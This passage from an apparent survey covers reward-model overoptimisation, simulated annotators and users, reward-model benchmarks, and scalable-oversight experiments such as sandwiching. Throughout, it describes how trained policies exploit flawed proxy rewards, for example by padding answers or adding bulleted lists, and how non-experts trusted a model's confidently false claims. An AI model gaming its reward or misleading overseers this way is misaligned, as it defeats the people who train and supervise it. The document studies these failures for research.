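| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

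Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had much more similar gold scores.

Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

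If the variances are equal, only half the apparent gain is real. The gold score still never goes down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL. A KL penalty, a common defence, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

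### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in gold score ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

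K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of labelled pairs, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit holds because M pairs contain at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The researchers also show that a suitable choice of pairs, proxy and starting policy achieves a gain of the same order.

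If M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the data allow a gain of at most 4.17σ. Doubling the number of labels raises this only to 4.33σ. The result also suggests that K, which sets how far to optimise, should grow roughly as log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. For proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 labels, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They then fitted

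highest gold score = a + b√(log M)

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly rule out linear growth in M but hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. That difference was clearer for the two larger proxies.

The researchers tested noisy labels by drawing them from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fit was looser, at 94.7% to 96.3% compared with 97.0% to 99.2% without noise, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers suggest that noisy labels need larger datasets before the law shows up clearly.

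The number of prompts in this experiment grew with the number of labels. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts, and a developer who collects more labels on the same prompts might see a smaller improvement. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

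### Blind spots that the gold model shares

The gold model supplies both the training labels and the final scores, so a fall in the gold score must come from the proxy or from how the policy exploits it. The set-up is good for studying how a proxy diverges from its target under optimisation, but it can't show whether the target matches what people want.

One prompt in the 2022 study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers a small proxy picked.

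| N | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model catches the proxy's mistake about the tornado. But it also scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so the experiment counts moving from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement.

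A constructed example shows how this affects the curves. Suppose people care only about content, but the gold model also likes length.

| Answer | People | Gold model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Correct but padded | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Long nonsense | 0 | 0 | 7 |

As optimisation moves the policy from the short answer to the padded one, the gold score rises by 1 while human ratings fall by 2. The experiment detects overoptimisation only when the policy starts producing nonsense, although people would have stopped the optimisation earlier.

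Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between labels and what people intend. They also warn that its results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are correlated with one another. If two networks share an architecture and were trained on similar text, one may imitate the other more easily than it would imitate people. The gap between proxy and gold would then be smaller than the gap between a proxy and human judges, and a developer who relied on the curves might optimise for too long.

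Using different model families for the gold model and the proxies, as Aouad and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since different families can be trained on much of the same text. It also doesn't address errors in the gold model, such as scoring padded answers too highly, because the proxies learn those errors from its labels.

Changing the judge is a useful further check. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) developed a method that retrains the proxy during training, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is likely to produce. They chose an 8-billion-parameter gold model for its high score on a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. With this model as judge, a standard method beat the reference summaries on a summarisation task 62.9% of the time, and their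 method 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, the figures were 57.0% and 70.4%.

The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one particular gold model. But in both tests the judge that scored the answers had also labelled the training data, so the results show only that the method is better at learning its judge's preferences. Only people could confirm that the summaries are better.

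### Imitating annotators

A gold model always gives the same answer, so it doesn't reproduce the way human annotators disagree with one another and with themselves. To imitate this variation, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, created 13 simulated annotators by giving several commercial language models different instructions and examples, and they randomly reversed 25% of the labels. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

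They then ran the whole procedure twice, once with simulated annotators labelling the training pairs and judging the final answers, and once with crowd workers doing both. The score was the percentage of answers that the judges preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The table shows the six methods they trained in both versions, all starting from a small language model, LLaMA 7B.

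| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-N answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Training on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation was 0.94, with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 includes models the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Only four of the six methods learn from preferences, and the simulation ordered those four correctly. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, dates from 2023, and uses simple instructions and one base model.

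Dubois and colleagues also tested a single GPT-4 annotator, which matched human judgements as well as the pool of 13 did but gave misleading results about training. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. With human labels and human judges, the methods' scores rose and then fell as optimisation continued, so overoptimisation also happens with real people. The pool of noisy annotators reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the scores kept rising, and best-of-1,024 wrongly appeared much better than reinforcement learning.

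The researchers suggest that human inconsistency degrades the reward model and so makes it easier to exploit. On their measure of inconsistency, people scored 0.35, the noisy pool 0.43 and GPT-4 0.10. But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 gold model labelled every pair consistently and policies still overoptimised the proxies trained on its labels.

### Imitating users

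Evaluating an agent that handles a whole conversation requires someone for it to talk to as well as a judge. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct final state and tells the customer everything the task requires. Several studies in 2026 checked whether these simulated customers are good substitutes for people.

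Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had first run every task five times with a simulated customer and then chosen three tasks at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The agent was always GPT-4o. They measured the gap between simulated and human results as

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

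where i is one of the six difficulty levels and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was 50% by design, so overall the two look close. But the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. On the tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

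Part of this gap is probably chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, so it could have completed some of the "impossible" tasks even with the simulated customer. This can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the study compared every group with the same simulated results.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
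|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates differed statistically significantly between the two American dialects across all ages, but not between countries. The dialect gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 also raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% over the full set of 115 retail tasks.

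*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. Its User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare customers' behaviour (style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors), one compares success rates, and one compares ratings of the agent. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

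Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features of its behavior more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

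Simulators also rated the agent higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for overall quality and by 55% for human-likeness. The benchmark's automatic check did not match people's opinions either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures successful, and a third of those it marked as successes at best partly successful. These disagreements show that the check and people's opinions measure different things, but not that the check was wrong each time, since people may have overlooked a wrong entry in the database.

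### When the right ranking is enough

A simulator can be wrong about every agent's success rate and still rank the agents correctly if its error is the same for each. Suppose two agents succeed with 60% and 55% of people. If a lenient simulator adds 14 points to both, the better agent still scores higher, 74% to 69%. But if it adds only 5 points to the better agent and 14 to the other, the better agent scores lower, 65% to 69%.

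Agreement on rankings is enough when researchers only want to choose a method and will then retrain it with human labels. AlpacaFarm was built for this purpose, and its results show that good rankings do not guarantee good individual labels. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on its noisy labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. Labels from the single GPT-4 annotator, which ranked the methods wrongly, produced a policy that won 50%, and human labels produced one that won 55%.

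Individual judgements have to be right when the labels train a model for release, or when a company wants to know how often its agent will succeed or why it fails. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. A team that studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help it cope with confused or incomplete requests.

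*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two standards. It tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as websites and games. Each simulator talked to the same nine agents, and the researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed. They then compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

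The simulator that ranked the nine agents most accurately ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs correctly and scored 74 out of 100 for keeping to each person's goals, requirements and style. Another simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, scored 83 on the same measure but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. With only nine agents, this difference of about four pairs could be due to chance. The rankings also have the same weakness as a gold model, because one language model interpreted the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

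A simulator can lose the information needed for a ranking. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and another delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

Existing checks on simulators often miss such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favour one agent, and tested whether four earlier sets of measures gave it lower scores. The best set detected six faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four failed to detect the favouritism, which is the fault most likely to change a ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed both the measures and the faults.

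Checking a user simulator's ranking of agents against the ranking from human users is safer than relying on the simulator's realism score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the order of the leading agents changes with human users, the simulated ranking can't be used to choose between them.

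## Reward-model benchmarks and what they predict about training

Because training a policy for every test is expensive, developers usually choose a reward model for a language model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known quality. In the simplest format, the reward model scores two answers to each prompt:

accuracy = pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score / all pairs

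Random guessing gets 50% pairwise accuracy. Without ties, this metric counts correctly ordered pairs, just as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does in control tasks. Benchmark designers can determine the better answer by human vote, by a rule if the prompt sets a condition such as a word limit, or by a program that runs code or compares a number with the known solution.

### How RewardBench 2 works

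RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which keeps them separate from the tests that developers later run on the trained model.

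| Area | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Who or what fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program |
| Maths | 183 | The result is correct | A majority of model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as it should | A language model with written criteria, then a manual check |
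| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | The way the answers were made: wrong ones respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers, such as a colour of the rainbow | The researchers |

In every area except ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random guessing would get 25% of prompts right. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would get about 73% of them right if its errors were independent, since 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. In the ties area, every valid answer should score higher than every invalid one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among valid answers. The final score is the average over the six areas.

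### Good for picking answers, less good for training

Malik and colleagues compared these scores with performance in two uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The benchmark score and the average test result had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

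They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the Tulu family | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the Tulu family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
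| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also picked the best answers in best-of-16 sampling. But training with it raised the average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

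The first two rows show why reports of a benchmark's predictive power can differ so much. In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the result after PPO is 0.88 across those twelve reward models, but −0.26 across the nine good ones alone. The benchmark identifies reward models bad enough to spoil training, some of which the researchers had made by reversing the training labels, but it is little help in choosing among the good ones.

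Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and that the reward model should share its origins with the language model it trains. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Asking people about the trained models

RewardBench 2 compares reward models with automatic tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared them with human opinion and introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One half contains 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers, labelled by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. The other half contains questions with checkable solutions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction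 following. Each question has 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer.

To find out which measures predict training results, Frick and colleagues ran the training with nine reward models:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model chose its favourite answer to each prompt, and the researchers paired it with a lower-ranked one.
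3. They trained a copy of the language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without scoring any new answers.
4. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The trained models received ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. On the Elo scale that Chatbot Arena uses, the 44-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings means people should prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a language model rated slightly below the original, although these differences are within the margin of error.

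Accuracy on the human votes predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model by its weaker subject areas instead of its average, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing chatbots predicted almost nothing about the results of training with it. By contrast, the simulated users discussed earlier can be useful for comparing agents even if they get only the ranking right. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out when a reward model's results are added up for each chatbot, but during training each error rewards the wrong response.

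With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measure probably looks more predictive than it is. DPO is a mild test too, because the reward model labels the answers once and training doesn't search for new answers that it scores wrongly. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

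### Two judges with the same score

A later comparison, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used PPO and found a much larger difference. It studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better of two answers. The two models compared, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments. The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than usual because the researchers split each item into pairs and left out the ties.

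| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Right for the wrong reason: Qwen3-14B | Right for the wrong reason: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge then supervised the training of a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's answer with a ready-made answer from another model. Qwen3-8B earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also got −1 if its answer exceeded a length limit, which was between 40% and 60% above the length of the ready-made answer. All other settings were identical.

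The reward rose steadily in both training runs, one with Qwen3-14B as judge and the other with RRM-32B, so a developer who watched only the reward would have considered both successful. The policy's average over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, where a judge picks the right answer for a bad reason. The last two columns of the table give the share of each judge's correct verdicts that are spurious in this sense. In their example, a person says a presentation went terribly. The better reply offers sympathy and advice, and the worse one lectures about the brain. The judge picks the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list.

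Suppose the better answer also has the neater layout in 75 of 100 benchmark pairs. A reward model that scores only layout gets 75% accuracy, the same as one that scores content and is wrong on a quarter of the pairs. But a policy trained against the first model can raise its reward by adding lists to every answer, without improving any of them.

To measure spurious correctness, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference reason for each label and then check whether the judge's reason matched it. For two of the benchmarks, Gemini wrote the reference after seeing which answer had won. A different reason may also sometimes be just as valid. Gemini's verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of 53 cases (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

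Lai and colleagues also trained four judges of their own from Qwen3 models. Across all the judges they used for training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final average, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts with both the right answer and a matching reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published figures for the other six judges give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons would therefore have helped most with the one judge that failed badly. The quality of Qwen3-14B's reasons may not be the only explanation for its success, because it belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues had found that this matters.

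The training experiments support the idea more strongly. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the reward also required a matching reason, spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. A policy trained with the second judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the first.

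### Accurate but slow

A reward model can also fail in training even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the size of the differences between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure how spread out these scores are with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

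Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | True reward | Chance at the start | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 40% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Good | 1 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.90 |

X orders all three pairs correctly, while Y gets the poor and fair answers the wrong way round, for an accuracy of 67%. The reward variance is 0.000044 for X and 0.052 for Y. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, each step changes the logarithm of an answer's weight by

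step size × chance of the answer × (its score − average score)

The average score is 0.506 under X and 0.23 under Y. Before multiplying by the step size, the push towards the good answer is therefore 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014 under X and 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.067 under Y. With a step size of 10, one step raises the chance of the good answer from 10% to 10.2% under X and to 22.6% under Y. The average true reward rises from 0.300 to 0.307 under X and to 0.364 under Y.

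Multiplying X's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The problem remains when most of a reward model's score range falls on answers that this policy rarely writes. A different policy might write those answers often and learn quickly from the same reward model. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, which a single leaderboard cannot show.

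They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly, as long as the inaccurate model gives a very high score to a good answer.

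In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the six included the compressed model, which was perfectly accurate but produced slow improvement. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

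Early in training, one of the less accurate reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. Over longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner with such models and could fall because of reward hacking. High variance makes a policy learn faster, but what it learns still depends on the reward model's accuracy. Slow learning also can't explain the collapse with RRM-32B, since the policy in that run readily increased its reward.

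### Errors that help

Benchmarks count every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of an error depends on what the policy already tends to write:

- An error is harmful if a bad answer scores higher than the best one, which invites reward hacking. A middling score for a bad answer can also slow training down if the policy writes that answer often.
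- An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's current average, or if the policy almost never writes the answer.
- An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one.

One of their simulations shows the helpful kind of error. The best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.62, so the formula above gives a push of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 towards the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 towards the mediocre one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and with so little variety left, it learns very slowly that a better answer exists. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1, the push towards it becomes slightly negative and the policy moves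 directly to the best answer.

The same thing can happen with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to write responses that obeyed two rules at once. One rule, for example, was to start with a verb. When one rule was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each rule could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that obeyed both could then work better, although partial credit worked better in some cases.

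They also adjusted the accuracy score to ignore a wrongly ordered pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They tested this with 13 reward models and four language models, again using ArmoRM as the gold standard. The adjusted score usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory of which errors are harmful has not yet produced a reliable test.

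### What benchmarks remain good for

Accuracy is still useful. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, because only the order of the scores matters. They also note that in reinforcement learning, more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. Benchmarks are also quick to run. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, so developers can discard the worst candidates before using any of them in training.

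A benchmark that matches the intended use can predict training results much better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Scores on its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. Low correlations in other studies may therefore be partly due to testing reward models on material that doesn't match the intended use.

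*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, calls RewardBench a useful guide but notes that a higher score did not always lead to a better chatbot. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, whereas their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

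A sensible procedure is to use a benchmark to shortlist reward models, then test them on answers from the policy they will train. This shows how accurate they are on those answers and whether their scores differ enough for the policy to learn from. Short training runs should follow, tracking a separate measure of quality alongside the reward. In the R-Align comparison, the outside tests revealed the collapse while the reward kept rising.

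### Predicting results is not the same as knowing what people want

Even a benchmark that predicted training results perfectly would show only that a reward model is good for producing those results. Whether the results reflect what people want depends on how the researchers measured them. Malik and colleagues and Lai and colleagues mostly used tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used another reward model, which has the same weaknesses as any gold model.

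Frick and colleagues came closest by using human votes, but voters respond to style as well as content. When they adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable questions did not change. Some of the benchmark's predictive power therefore came from a preference for certain styles of presentation that both sets of voters shared.

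Individual preferences are harder to predict than average ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Those correlations are low, but two other personalised benchmarks had even lower ones, between 0.03 and 0.14.

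In robotics, the usual measure is even further from human preferences. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that researchers often check whether a reward model's scores rise from frame to frame in a video of a successful task. A reward model can pass this test by recognising progress and still miss damage along the way. When a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, the scores from all three reward models tested kept rising. On real robot runs ranked by people, these models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% for tool use.

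*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating the accuracy of the feedback separately from the ability of the trained model. That requires labels from someone who can recognise a good answer. If voters overlook the same errors in the benchmark and after training, benchmark scores can correlate strongly with training results even though both miss those errors.

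## Expert labels held back for the final test

Someone who knows the right answers can expose errors that voters overlook. Some researchers therefore choose a task with reliable answers, have less knowledgeable people or models supervise it without those answers, and use the answers only to score the result. The answers serve the same purpose as the hidden reward in a simulator, but the task can be one whose reward nobody could write as a formula. The supervisors' mistakes also come from real ignorance, so researchers don't have to simulate them.

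### Non-experts, a model and absent experts

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed this design for language models that know more about a subject than their supervisors. For example, GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text, but when asked for health advice, it imitated a random internet user by default. Researchers call the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who try to get reliable work out of it, and experts, who judge the result at the end. In the discussion below the post, Cotra agreed that the training should not use any data from the experts.

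Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified early version in which the non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The experiment therefore tested how good the non-experts' labels could be, not a reward learned from them.

One task used MMLU, which has exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then a different 100 without it.

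| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with an unreliable model did better than either did alone. They learned to distrust its arithmetic, to ask about each option in a fresh conversation, and to demand quotations they could look up in the story. But they also accepted some false claims that the model made confidently. The group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. Without an answer key, the wrong labels would have looked as trustworthy as the right ones.

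The answers were not fully withheld, however, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but they may have learned most of what they needed from the first few. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each task whose score without help (84% and 89%) was so high that they hardly counted as a non-expert. The exclusions left eight people and made it harder to observe cases in which the model doesn't help.

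### A hidden specification for a website

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied the same roles to software. The non-expert wants a website but can't write a professional specification. The withheld answer is a detailed requirements document, which a language model wrote by examining a real website. In their method, a model asks the user to choose or rank options for one part of the site at a time and uses the replies to plan later questions. The score is the share of the withheld document's requirements that the resulting document meets, averaged over 37 cases.

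| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
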